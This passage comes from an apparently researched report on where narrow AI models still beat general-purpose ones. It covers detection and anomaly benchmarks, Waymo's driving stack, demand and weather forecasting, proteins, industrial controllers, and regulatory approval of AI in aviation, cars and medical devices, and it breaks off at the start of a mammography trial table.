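*Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) tests how much training on a task's own images helps. Its benchmark contains 100 data sets with about 164,000 images, including X-rays, aerial photographs and pictures of industrial parts. Models are scored by mean average precision (mAP), which combines how many objects a model finds with how many of its boxes are correct.

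A predicted box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes are 10 pixels square and the predicted one is shifted 2 pixels to one side, they share 80 of 120 pixels, an overlap of 0.67. The score averages results for required overlaps from 0.5 to 0.95, so a useful box can still lose points.

| Labeled images from the task | Model | mAP, industrial sets | mAP, all sets |
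|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| None | GroundingDINO | 10.3 | 15.7 |
| Ten examples per class | YOLOv8 nano | 23.9 | 20.1 |
| Ten examples per class | GroundingDINO, fine-tuned | 37.5 | 33.3 |
| 10% of the training images | YOLOv8 medium | 51.9 | 41.7 |
| All training images | YOLOv8 medium | 64.9 | 56.4 |
| All training images | LW-DETR medium | 68.5 | 59.4 |

YOLOv8 and LW-DETR are small, fast detectors. With full training, even the smallest YOLOv8 scored 64.0 on the industrial sets, about six times the score of the best model without training. Carion and colleagues report that fine-tuning SAM 3 on ten examples per class also raised its score on the whole benchmark, from 15.2 without training to 36.5.

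The benchmark understates how well models perform on ordinary objects without further training, because Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately chose data sets that a model could not solve from class names alone. On an easier collection, GroundingDINO scored 49.2 without further training. But factory defects are probably closer to the harder collection.

Ten examples can also produce better results than those in the table. In a 2025 competition on 20 of the data sets, the winning team scored 62.3 on the industrial ones with ten examples per class, compared with 37.8 for fine-tuned GroundingDINO. The team started from a detector pretrained on millions of web images and generated extra labels automatically, among other techniques.

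General-purpose models have improved quickly without task-specific training. On the same 20 data sets, given only class names, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.9. Gare and colleagues found no specialized model that exceeded 17.2 without fine-tuning. On the industrial sets, Gemini 3 Pro reached 26.2 with instructions and example images, and 32.7 when a program searched for a better prompt. General-purpose models may therefore displace open-vocabulary detectors before they can compete with detectors trained for one factory.

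The trained detectors have an even greater advantage in speed. In *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned several models on each of the 100 data sets and timed them on an Nvidia T4, a modest data center chip.

| Fully trained model | mAP, all sets | Milliseconds per image | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR nano | 58.6 | 2.5 | 400 |
| RF-DETR 2x-large | 63.5 | 15.6 | 64 |
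| GroundingDINO tiny | 62.3 | 310 | 3 |

The last column assumes that the chip processes images one after another without overheating. Robinson and colleagues paused between images to prevent overheating, and they timed GroundingDINO with less optimized software, so its real speed disadvantage is probably smaller than 20-fold. Still, one T4 running GroundingDINO could not keep up with the connector line, while one running RF-DETR nano could serve many such lines. The largest RF-DETR model scores 89.0 when an overlap of 0.5 is enough, and this looser measure is more relevant to a factory that only needs to know roughly where a fault is.

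Roboflow employees built both RF-DETR and the benchmark. But they included models from other developers in the comparison, and small trained detectors from several of those developers performed nearly as well as RF-DETR.

### A general-purpose model as inspector

An inspector has to pass good parts as well as catch bad ones, and general-purpose models have done this poorly. *MMR-AD* (Yao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave several of these models a picture of a good part beside a picture of the part to inspect, and compared their answers with those of anomaly detectors trained on all the images of good parts for the same product.

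On VisA, a collection of images of products such as circuit boards, GPT-5 caught 94.5% of the defective parts, compared with 80.3% for PatchCore. But only 63.3% of the parts GPT-5 flagged were defective, compared with 90.7% for PatchCore. These figures and each model's overall accuracy imply that GPT-5 wrongly flagged roughly seven in ten good parts, and PatchCore about one in eight. GPT-5 was also much worse at locating the faults.

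More than half of the test images showed defective parts, but only one part in 1,000 on the connector line is defective. At that rate, only about one in 1,000 of GPT-5's alarms would be real. GPT-5 would not help much as a second check either. Of the 1,098 parts that the line's first model flagged, it would also flag about 94 of the real defects and 720 of the false alarms, raising the share of real alarms from 9% to about 12%.

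The comparison favored the trained detectors in two ways. They learned from many good images while GPT-5 was given only one, and Yao and colleagues chose each detector's threshold after seeing which worked best. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, so a current model might do considerably better.

Yao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open-weight multimodal model, on images of other products. This raised its accuracy on VisA from 65.9% to 74.9%, and to 79.0% when the prompt listed the faults that could occur. PatchCore, which needed images of defect-free examples of each product, reached 83.0%. A factory starting a new product might accept the fine-tuned model's lower accuracy for the first few days, while it collects those images.

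*AD-Copilot* (2026) describes another specialized multimodal model, which answered 82.3% of the questions correctly on MMAD, a multiple-choice test about industrial images. However, *RobustMAD* (2026) argues that the multiple-choice format does not reflect the open-ended questions of real inspection.

### Harder tests for anomaly detectors

Trained anomaly detectors are less reliable than their best-known scores suggest. MVTec, a machine vision company, built the standard benchmark, MVTec AD, from more than 5,000 images of 15 kinds of object and surface. *SubspaceAD* (2026) reports detection AUCs on this benchmark of 99.2% for its own method and 99.5% for a rival. *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset* (Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues, 2025) observed that the leading methods often differed by less than a percentage point.

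The MVTec AD 2 benchmark for defect detection includes transparent and overlapping objects, very small defects, and lighting that can change between training and testing. In the tests published with it, the leading methods averaged below 60% on a measure of how fully a detector marks each defective area. Newer methods have probably improved on this, but lighting changes in a factory, such as a lamp dimming with age, could still cause problems.

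Battery electrodes are also hard to inspect. *LIBAD* (2026) adapted four existing methods to combine ordinary images with X-rays. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the defects, the methods wrongly flagged between 59.5% and 68.1% of the good electrodes. No manufacturer could throw away that much of its output, so people would have to recheck most of the electrodes.

### A shared backbone with a small head

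Many inspection systems combine a general vision model with a small part made for one product. The general model, called the backbone, turns the image into embeddings. Engineers freeze its parameters and train only a small head that turns the embeddings into a decision. If the backbone gives 384 numbers per patch, a simple head that distinguishes five kinds of fault has fewer than 2,000 parameters. An anomaly detector can work without a trained head by comparing the embeddings with stored ones, as PatchCore does.

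This design suits edge cameras, which process images on the device instead of sending them to a data center. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) uses the smallest DINOv3 transformer, which has 21 million parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 42 megabytes, which the low-power phone memory described earlier could transfer in under a millisecond. The largest DINOv3 model has about 7 billion parameters and would need more than a quarter of a second. Freezing the backbone also prevents the system from forgetting old products when a new one is added.

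A better general backbone does not always improve inspection. In *LIBAD*, replacing the first DINO model with DINOv3 reduced the share of good electrodes that the best method wrongly flagged from 75.0% to 59.5%. But *SubspaceAD* found no overall gain from the largest DINOv3 model over an older DINOv2 one, and *MATCH* (2026) kept an older type of network that needed less computation and scored about as well or better. Training the features for inspection can help more. *ADPretrain* (2025) raised PatchCore's AUC on VisA from 82.8% to 92.9% by replacing ordinary DINOv2 features with ones pretrained to separate normal from abnormal images.

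The frozen backbone is an unusual case of supply because it runs on every image and does most of the computation. A factory that shares one backbone among 20 stations has also partly consolidated its models. RF-DETR is also a case of supply, since it starts from DINOv2 and is then trained on the customer's images. A factory that only retrains its YOLO detector has made no change. Replacement would mean letting a model like Gemini decide which parts to reject, and the test results give little reason to do that on a fast line. However, benchmarks do not show what factories run, and a prompted model might be good enough for a workshop that inspects 50 varied parts a day.

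### Perception in self-driving cars

A self-driving car has to detect objects, track them, predict where they will go and choose a path. Developers once used many separate models for these jobs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) mentions one module for detecting pedestrians, another for tracking cars and another for traffic lights. Waymo concluded that this arrangement was unmaintainable at scale and has moved to "fewer, high-capacity, specialized foundation models".

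Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the main components:

- The sensor fusion encoder combines data from cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar. It outputs objects and embeddings for fast reactions.
- The driving VLM, a vision-language model, interprets rare scenes. If a vehicle is on fire beside a clear lane, for example, it can signal that the car should turn around.
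- The world decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car.

The full models are too big for the car, so Waymo trains smaller student models with the same overall structure to imitate them. A separate system checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and can block it. This check may also help with vehicle approval rules.

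Waymo has found vision-language models too slow for real-time control and not good enough at judging space on their own. At 50 kilometers an hour, a car travels 1.4 meters in 100 milliseconds and 14 meters in a second. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, illustrated the need for speed to the newsletter Understanding AI with the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car. The newsletter's article *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds Waymo's approach similar to the way Tesla and Wayve, two other developers, describe theirs. That is evidence of a shared direction, but company descriptions leave out much of what runs in the car.

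Waymo's system is mainly an example of consolidation, in which one model serves several tasks within a single domain. Its foundation model also underlies the simulator in which the company tests its driving software and the "critic" that looks for bad driving. Waymo says it trained the driving VLM "using Gemini", which leaves unclear whether the VLM began as a copy of Gemini or learned from its answers. In either case, Waymo fine-tuned the VLM on driving data and gave it a limited role, while faster specialized components handle immediate reactions.

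## Forecasting, scientific models and control systems

Waymo's software plans a car's path as a list of positions. Sales forecasts, weather maps, protein structures and motor commands are also made of numbers, and little of the data needed to predict them exists as text. Language models used in these fields have often worked alongside narrow models, for example by writing the surrounding code.

### Three ways to forecast demand

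Every night, the hypothetical retailer forecasts sales for 200,000 products. A local model does this from one product's history alone. Exponential smoothing, among the simplest, keeps a running level ℓ and updates it after each day's sales y:

ℓₜ = α·yₜ + (1 − α)·ℓₜ₋₁

In simple exponential smoothing, if the level is 100, the product sells 120 units today and the smoothing weight α is 0.3, the new level is 106, which is also the forecast for tomorrow. Fuller versions add trend and seasonal patterns. ARIMA, another classical family of models, predicts from recent values and recent forecast errors.

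A global model learns from all the products together, so its forecasts for a product with three weeks of sales benefit from patterns in older products' sales. It can be a set of boosted trees, such as LightGBM, or a neural network, such as DeepAR or the Temporal Fusion Transformer.

A pretrained time-series model has learned from other organizations' series and can forecast a new one without further training. *TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) describes Google's latest such model, which has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion data points. The model cuts each series into patches of 32 values and adds blank patches for the future. Some layers compare patches of the same series over time, and others compare different series at the same moment, so a planned promotion can raise the sales forecast. The model fills in all the blanks in one pass and gives nine quantiles for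 each step. A 90th percentile of 130 units, for example, means an estimated 10% chance of selling more than that. Like TabPFN, TimesFM-3 is a domain foundation model.

### Benchmark standings

The 100 tasks in fev-bench come from areas such as energy, retail and healthcare, according to *Chronos-2* (2026), a paper on Amazon's forecasting model. The benchmark compares each model with a "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous season. If rᵢ is the model's error on task i divided by the naive forecast's error, then

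skill = 100 × (1 − (r₁ · r₂ · … · r_N)^(1/N))

Ratios of 0.5 and 0.72 on two tasks would give a skill of 40. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRSI*, list these scores:

| Model | Use of the task's own data | Skill, all quantiles | Skill, median only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 | Reads it as context | 49.0 | 37.8 |
| Chronos-2 | Reads it as context | 47.3 | 35.5 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | Trains on it | 32.2 | 20.5 |
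| CatBoost | Trains on it | 23.0 | 23.7 |
| AutoARIMA | Fits each series | 21.3 | 11.6 |
| LightGBM | Trains on it | 21.0 | 21.7 |

TimesFM-3's error across all quantiles was about 25% lower than that of the best trained model in the table and 35% lower than LightGBM's. For a retailer that needs only one number per product, TimesFM-3's advantage over the best trained model is less than 20%.

*t0* (2026) reports that on GIFT-Eval, another benchmark, TimesFM-3's error is 46% of the naive forecast's, with IBM's Granite-PatchTST-FM next at 47%. The comparison covers only pretrained models used without further training. It excludes conventional statistical methods, which the paper describes as systematically outperformed. Model size mattered surprisingly little, since a model with 256 million parameters slightly outscored one with 2.45 billion.

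TabPFN-3.5 can also forecast if software first turns each series into a table of calendar and seasonal features. Prior Labs reports that it came sixth on fev-bench without tuning on time series, 1.1 points above TabPFN-TS-3, the company's time-series version. TabPFN-TS-3 was built on an older and weaker base model, so this result doesn't show that such tuning is useless. The models ahead of TabPFN-3.5 were all designed for time series, and they can be far faster. In an earlier comparison, Prior Labs listed a runtime of 234.6 seconds for TabPFN-TS-3 and 0.8 seconds for Chronos-2. In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, the statistician Rob Hyndman warns that a leaderboard's top model may be the wrong choice if its lead is small and it takes ten times as long to run.

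### Forecasts on unseen data

Public benchmarks may overstate the accuracy of pretrained models. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, cite an audit of 401 data sets used to test such models, which found that only about 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. They therefore generated 7,200 new series from nine known processes. The error of TimesFM-3 was never more than 1.31 times that of the best method for a given process and length of history, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times that of the best in at least one case. The classical methods fell furthest behind when they had only two years of monthly data. With four or more years, automatic ARIMA was 21% to 24% more accurate than TimesFM-3 on seasonal series that an ARIMA process had produced. On 101 real economic series from after the model's documented training period, the difference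 between the two approaches was not statistically significant.

Results on private company data are similar. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 25 methods at Field Nation, a marketplace for technical repair work. For individual customers, DeepAR and another neural network trained on the company's own data had the lowest average errors, 0.806 and 0.809. An older version of TimesFM came third with 0.831, and LightGBM scored 0.908. A plain seasonal forecast would score around 1. The two networks need longer histories and skipped about a tenth of the cases, so their lead is less secure than the scores suggest.

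Careful training on local data can still improve retail sales forecasts. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (Iyer and Dabbeeru, 2026) tested trees, three pretrained models and two kinds of neural network on public data from four retailers. Averaging the forecasts of a tuned LightGBM and a tuned neural network that follows each item through planned prices and promotions gave the lowest error in 22 of 27 combinations of data set and level of detail. For items left out of training, though, LightGBM sometimes forecast only two thirds of actual sales.

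### Decathlon's switch

The sports retailer Decathlon uses a fine-tuned version of Chronos-2, a pretrained model, in production to forecast weekly sales in Southeast Asia and Latin America, according to *How Decathlon runs demand forecasting at scale with Chronos-2* by Bruned, Giruzzi and colleagues. They report that for forecasts 12 weeks ahead, the sum of all errors as a share of total sales fell from 39% to 28% in Southeast Asia and from 53% to 38% in Latin America.

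Decathlon used to retrain its forecasting network every week, but now fine-tunes Chronos-2 only every six months. The model takes recent sales as input, so it can adjust to many changes in demand without further training. A weekly run costs about $0.03 in computing. Preparing a new region takes two to three months instead of six.

The accuracy figures come from a non-randomized comparison of Chronos-2 with an unspecified "legacy forecasting tool", and Amazon employees co-wrote the account. In Decathlon's own benchmark, other models outperformed Chronos-2 on roughly 40% of products, and the company plans to combine several models. Even so, this is a clear case of consolidation, because one pretrained model, with a fine-tuned version for each region, does work that once needed much more local engineering.

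Alibaba's 1688 site also ran an online A/B test in January 2026 that compared a new narrow forecaster with the narrow one in production. *CEDAR* (2026) reports that the new model, which predicts how demand will respond to advertising budgets, performed better.

### Weather, six hours at a time

A weather forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere at every point of a three-dimensional grid. Forecasters produce the analysis by data assimilation, which corrects a recent short forecast with new observations from satellites, balloons and weather stations. A physics-based model then calculates how air, heat and moisture will move over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast period.

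A learned weather model replaces those calculations with a neural network f, trained on decades of past analyses. If x(t) is the state at time t, then

x(t + 6 hours) = f(x(t), x(t − 6 hours))

The system feeds each prediction back in as input, so a 15-day forecast takes 60 steps, and early errors can grow along the way.

Such a model should also express uncertainty. Suppose a town will get either 10 or 16 millimeters of rain, with equal probability. A network trained to minimize squared error will predict 13, which never happens. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) instead trains its ensemble, a set of 51 forecasts, to minimize

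CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

where y is the outcome and X and X′ are random members of the ensemble. The single forecast of 13 scores 3. An ensemble with half its members at 10 and half at 16 scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, which is better because lower scores are better.

ECMWF put its first learned model, AIFS, into operation in February 2025 and an ensemble version in July. At launch, the ensemble beat the physics-based one on many measures, by up to 20%. According to ECMWF, it also runs over ten times faster and uses about 1,000 times less energy. Part of that saving comes from a coarser grid with roughly a hundred times fewer points. AIFS has points about 30 kilometers apart on 13 levels, compared with 9 kilometers apart on 137 levels in the physics model.

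The coarser grid probably makes forecasts of extreme weather less accurate. In April 2025, a storm dropped up to 446 millimeters of rain in a day on parts of the southern Alps, and both systems underestimated the peak. ECMWF found that AIFS seemed to miss by more and named resolution as a likely reason.

ECMWF still uses and invests in its physics model, which it upgraded together with AIFS on May 12, 2026 (ECMWF, 2026). The new AIFS predicts waves several days ahead substantially better than the new physics model, and its snow cover is closer to observations. But AIFS needs an analysis to start from, and that comes from physics-based data assimilation, so AIFS has taken over only part of the forecasting process.

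The same day, ECMWF stopped its experimental runs of learned models from outside, including Microsoft's Aurora and Nvidia's FourCastNet. The center was free to choose its methods, and it kept two specialized systems. The American weather agency, NOAA, made a similar choice in December 2025, when it launched a learned global model based on Google DeepMind's GraphCast. NOAA said the model needs 0.3% of the computing its physics model uses for a 16-day forecast, but was worse at predicting the intensity of tropical cyclones.

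### Proteins and irrigated fields

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, takes the sequence of amino acids and outputs a position for each atom, with a confidence score for each part of the chain. It also uses the sequences of related proteins, because two positions that tend to change together during evolution probably touch in the folded protein.

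DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on about 170,000 protein structures that laboratories had measured and published. In a blind competition to predict unpublished structures, its median score was 92.4 out of 100. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, but its output is still a set of atomic positions.

Much smaller models can replace simulations of a single place. Cagiano, Seyhan and colleagues (2026), in *Scenario Generalization and Sector Transfer in Real Surface Irrigation Surrogate Modelling*, trained models to predict water depth across a field for a given flow and duration. A physical simulation takes about two hours per scenario. After training on eight simulated scenarios, the best neural network predicted the other 32 in about a minute and explained 96% to 98% of the variation in depth on three fields. TabPFN-2.6 took nearly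 five hours on one of these fields and was slightly less accurate. On a field not used in training, no model explained more than 68% of the variation, so a farmer with a new field would still need some simulations.

### Calling narrow models as tools

A language model can use a specialized model without learning to do the same task. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson and colleagues had language model agents plan a search for small antibody fragments. The agents chose a protein language model, AlphaFold-Multimer and a physics-based program, and combined them to design 92 candidates. These specialized tools evaluated the structures. In laboratory tests, two of the candidates bound better to recent variants of the virus.

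In 2026, Liu and colleagues had Claude Fable 5, working as a coding agent, write programs around the forecasting model TimesFM-3 without changing the model's parameters. The agent could prepare inputs and correct outputs, and it saw its errors on past data before each revision. This raised the quantile skill on fev-bench from 49.0 to 51.2, about a 4% cut in error. When the agent proposed the same number of programs without learning from errors, the skill fell to 42.8, so its general knowledge alone made the forecasts worse.

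One of the agent's corrections was for a supply chain that ships nothing on certain holidays. For July 4, 2024, TimesFM-3 alone predicted 195 orders from one customer, but the customer ordered nothing. The agent wrote a rule that sets the forecast to zero if the customer has at least four past holidays on record and ordered nothing on 80% of them.

Once the programs are finished, TimesFM-3 and ordinary code produce the forecasts, and Claude answers no live requests. Claude supplies the programs rather than replacing the specialized model. In one task, on seasonal patterns in car production, the agent partly replaced TimesFM-3 by writing an even narrower model for the main forecast, which cut the error by 69%.

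### Controllers and their deadlines

A controller works in a loop: a sensor measures something, the controller compares the reading with a target, a valve or motor makes an adjustment, and the sensor measures again. The most common type, called PID, calculates the adjustment u from the error e:

u = K₁ × e + K₂ × (sum of past errors) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

Engineers choose the three constants for each machine. The calculation takes a few operations, and engineers can analyze in advance how the loop will behave.

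Late measurements can make a control loop oscillate. Suppose a room is 2°C too warm and each adjustment removes exactly the error it responds to. With a current reading, the error falls to zero in one step. If every reading is one step old, the error goes 2, 0, −2, −2, 0, 2 and keeps cycling. The deadline for responding therefore depends on how quickly the equipment changes. A motor may need a new command every millisecond, while a building's cooling system can wait minutes.

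*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes DeepMind's learned controller for cooling Google's data centers. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how possible settings would affect energy use, and the system selects the best settings that meet the safety limits. Savings in cooling energy grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after several months. If cooling used 10% of a center's electricity, a 30% saving would cut the total by 3%. DeepMind and Google reported in 2022 that later trials in two other facilities saved about 9% and 13%.

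Conventional software constrains the learned controller. The system discards settings whose predicted effects are too uncertain and checks the rest against a list of limits. The data center's local controller then checks them again against its own limits. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the ordinary automatic controls take over if something fails. These restrictions rule out some possible savings, but they are sensible because the networks were trained mostly on data from normal operation and their predictions may be wrong for unusual settings. A fixed limit on water temperature works regardless of a network's output, which also makes approval easier.

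To replace this controller, a general-purpose model would have to predict how one particular set of pumps and chillers will respond, and the sensor records are the best guide to that. Speed would not be an obstacle, because such a model could easily answer within five minutes.

### Fixed outputs, unwritten data and clear scores

The narrow models in these fields share three advantages. Their output has a fixed format, so being able to write or converse would not improve it. They learn from physical or historical records that text describes only loosely. Engineers can also score them against what happened, such as a shop's sales, the amount of rainfall, the positions of atoms or the electricity used by pumps.

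Access to data is a weaker barrier here than in payments, because past weather analyses and protein structures are largely public and a developer of general-purpose models could train on them. Google still built TimesFM-3 and AlphaFold 3 as separate models, as it did TabFM. This again supports the vindication reading, but it is not evidence that many small models will survive.

Scoring does not favor any kind of model, since the scores would quickly show if a general-purpose model did better. But scores also depend on what people choose to measure. At Field Nation, a simple formula based on last year's sales ranked second of 19 methods at forecasting the whole market but 23rd of 25 at forecasting individual customers. A company that measured only the whole-market forecasts would have seen little reason to replace the formula.

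## Certification and validation in safety-critical systems

Google could put DeepMind's cooling controller into service once its own engineers trusted it. A company that makes aircraft systems or medical devices also has to convince a regulator, usually before the first sale. Convincing a regulator is much easier when a model has one fixed job, though this has as much to do with how companies use and update the model as with how it learned.

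### What an approver needs

Suppose a company wants approval for software that marks possible fractures on X-rays of adult wrists. It could train a task-specific model or send each X-ray to a general-purpose model on a supplier's servers, with a prompt to look for fractures.

Whoever approves a medical product needs a statement of its intended use, covering what it does, for which patients, and which decisions it may influence. If a task-specific model can only mark places on an image, a short statement covers everything it does. A general-purpose model might also tell a nurse how much painkiller to give, so the company seeking approval has to block such questions or test the answers.

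The product also needs a bounded operating domain, meaning the conditions in which it should work. Here the domain is a list of X-ray machines, views and patient ages, and ordinary software can reject most images outside it. If clinicians can type their own questions, the company can't list every sentence they might type, and a small change in wording may change the answer.

Traceable requirements let an approver follow each safety requirement through the design to a test. In conventional software, the approver can trace a requirement to individual lines of code. This isn't possible in a neural network of any size, because no particular parameter makes the model find hairline fractures. In a paper for other aviation authorities, the EU's aviation safety agency treats a model's behavior as inseparable from its data and training (EASA, 2026), so the approver has to trace requirements through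 those instead. A company that trained its own model can show how many hairline fractures the training set contained and who labeled them. A company that rents a general-purpose model usually can't, and may not know whether its test images were in the training data.

Test cases have to resemble those a system will encounter in use. A company can collect wrist X-rays from a range of hospitals, but nobody has a comparable sample of everything clinicians might ask an AI assistant. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) acknowledges that generative devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive.

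Test results apply only to the model version the company tested, so a supplier's update to a hosted model can make them outdated. The FDA has asked device makers how they could detect and respond to such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

Most of these difficulties would shrink if the company froze an open-weight general-purpose model, fixed the prompt and restricted the output to marks on an image, though the unknown training data would remain a problem. Narrow, fixed uses are therefore easier to approve, and narrow models have an advantage mainly because they come with those properties.

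### Three billion hours without a failure

Testing alone can't establish very low failure rates. If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. If the wrist software finds 300 out of 300 fractures, its true miss rate could still be as high as 1%.

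For large airliners, regulators expect a failure that could cause a crash to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. To show this by testing, a company would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a thousand aircraft flying day and night 342 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

A change to the model can also restart the count of flight hours. If a supplier released a new version every three months, the thousand aircraft would fly about 2.2 million hours with each one. That would rule out only failure rates above 1.4 per million hours, which is roughly 1,400 times too high. The hours also have to be representative, since a billion hours in clear weather provide little evidence about performance in fog.

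### Monitors and limited authority

Aviation regulators accept evidence besides test hours. They examine how developers specified, wrote and checked the software, and they expect a design in which no single failure can cause a crash.

One common design adds a monitor, a simpler program that checks the output and switches to a backup if the output looks wrong. Suppose a learned landing aid gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 100,000 dangerous outputs. If the landing aid and the monitor fail independently, a dangerous output goes undetected once in a billion hours. A developer could support the first figure with 30,000 hours without a dangerous output, and the second with 300,000 simulated dangerous outputs that the monitor caught.

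The weak point in relying on a monitor to catch a model's dangerous outputs is the assumption that the two fail independently. Suppose the model produces a dangerous output once every 10,000 hours, and the limit for undetected ones is one per billion hours. If 1% of the dangerous outputs happen in fog that also blinds the monitor, one gets through every million hours, a thousand times more often than the limit allows.

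Designers can also limit a system's authority. An autopilot that can move the controls only slowly leaves the pilot time to override it, and a system that only gives advice has even less authority. Similarly, Waymo runs a separate check on each proposed path, and DeepMind's cooling controller operates within fixed limits.

These methods work best when a simple program can check the output. Engineers can write down limits for a path, a water temperature or a dose of insulin, but not for a free-text radiology report. A monitor for such reports might have to be nearly as capable as the model that generated them.

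### Aviation

EASA sorts AI into four levels. At Level 0, the AI automates information gathering with no link to decisions. At Level 1 it assists people, at Level 2 it acts under human oversight, and at Level 3 it works with little or no human intervention. EASA's 2024 guidance covers Levels 1 and 2, and the agency proposed a new edition in June 2026.

EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace reports that they cover supervised and unsupervised machine learning, and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular parts of aviation. Generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, are to be covered later.

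The US Federal Aviation Administration published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. The roadmap distinguishes AI that engineers train and then freeze from AI that keeps learning in service, and recommends an incremental approach that starts with lower-risk uses. A frozen narrow model fits this approach well.

Both agencies' work overlaps with an industry standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A joint committee has worked on AI standards since 2019. Its slides for an FAA meeting (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a draft with a target of December 31, 2026. Until the rules are final, companies and regulators will probably have to agree on much of the evidence case by case. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical discussions for this reason.

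### Road vehicles

The international car safety standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. For example, a perception model might fail to recognize a pedestrian behind a large umbrella. Engineers define what the function does and where it may operate, then sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They reduce the known hazards and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

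If the model does badly in heavy rain, the company can improve it or exclude heavy rain from its operating domain. If the company excludes heavy rain, the car also has to detect it and either stop safely or hand over to a driver. The standard therefore limits the model mainly by restricting the conditions in which the car may use it. A large model that performs several perception tasks can also operate within such limits, so the standard does not block the kind of consolidation Waymo describes.

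### The FDA's list and pre-approved changes

The FDA keeps a public list of AI-enabled medical devices it has authorized. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026) counts 1,614 entries, up from 1,451 a year earlier. The vendor IntuitionLabs puts radiology's share at 76%. The list is incomplete because the FDA finds devices mainly by searching for AI-related terms in public summaries and device classifications. It also doesn't show how many hospitals use each device.

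Device makers can get approval for some changes in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, a company describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. It can then make those changes without a new submission, though a major change to the intended use still requires one. IntuitionLabs reports that 10.2% of the AI devices cleared in 2025 had such a plan.

The plan for UpDoc, an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, shows how tight these limits can be. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the company may add languages, new insulin products and new ways to enter data, among other changes. Each new version must pass all of its automated tests, and glucose readings imported from another device must exactly match those entered by hand. The rules that calculate the dose must remain deterministic,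 so the same inputs always give the same dose.

A supplier's update to a general-purpose model would be hard to fit into such a plan, because the device maker can't describe in advance a change that another company hasn't designed yet.

### Has the FDA authorized a general-purpose model?

A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorized any generative AI device, and The Medical Futurist found none as of September 2026.

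The FDA cleared the UpDoc app in December 2025, and the company announced in June 2026 that its product uses "patient-facing large language models". Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) cites a 2024 news report that UpDoc's technology used several language models, including GPT-4. The FDA's decision summary mentions voice and text conversations but no language model. Innolitics, a regulatory consultancy, adds that the June announcement may concern a later version than the one the FDA cleared.

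The two accounts are compatible if the FDA classified UpDoc by the function the agency regulates, which is calculating a dose. A doctor sets the starting dose, the maximum, the glucose targets and the rule for adjustments. The patient reports readings in conversation, and a fixed program calculates the dose. The language model does not seem to set the dose, but it could still cause harm by recording a glucose reading of 115 as 150, because the program would then apply the doctor's rule to the wrong number.

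The insulin app UpDoc probably uses a general-purpose model, but only as the interface to a dose calculator. The FDA cleared UpDoc without a clinical study because it was similar enough to an earlier insulin device. That similarity would have been much harder to show if the language model had chosen the dose.

Foundation models are also used in products with conventional outputs. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a detector, built on a foundation model, that finds and locates suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays. The product's task is still narrow, whatever data its foundation model was trained on.

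### The mammography trial

Breast cancer screening shows how thoroughly researchers can validate a fixed model. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them detect cancers (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*). The trial therefore tested AI as an aid to radiologists, who still made the diagnosis.

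| Measure | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
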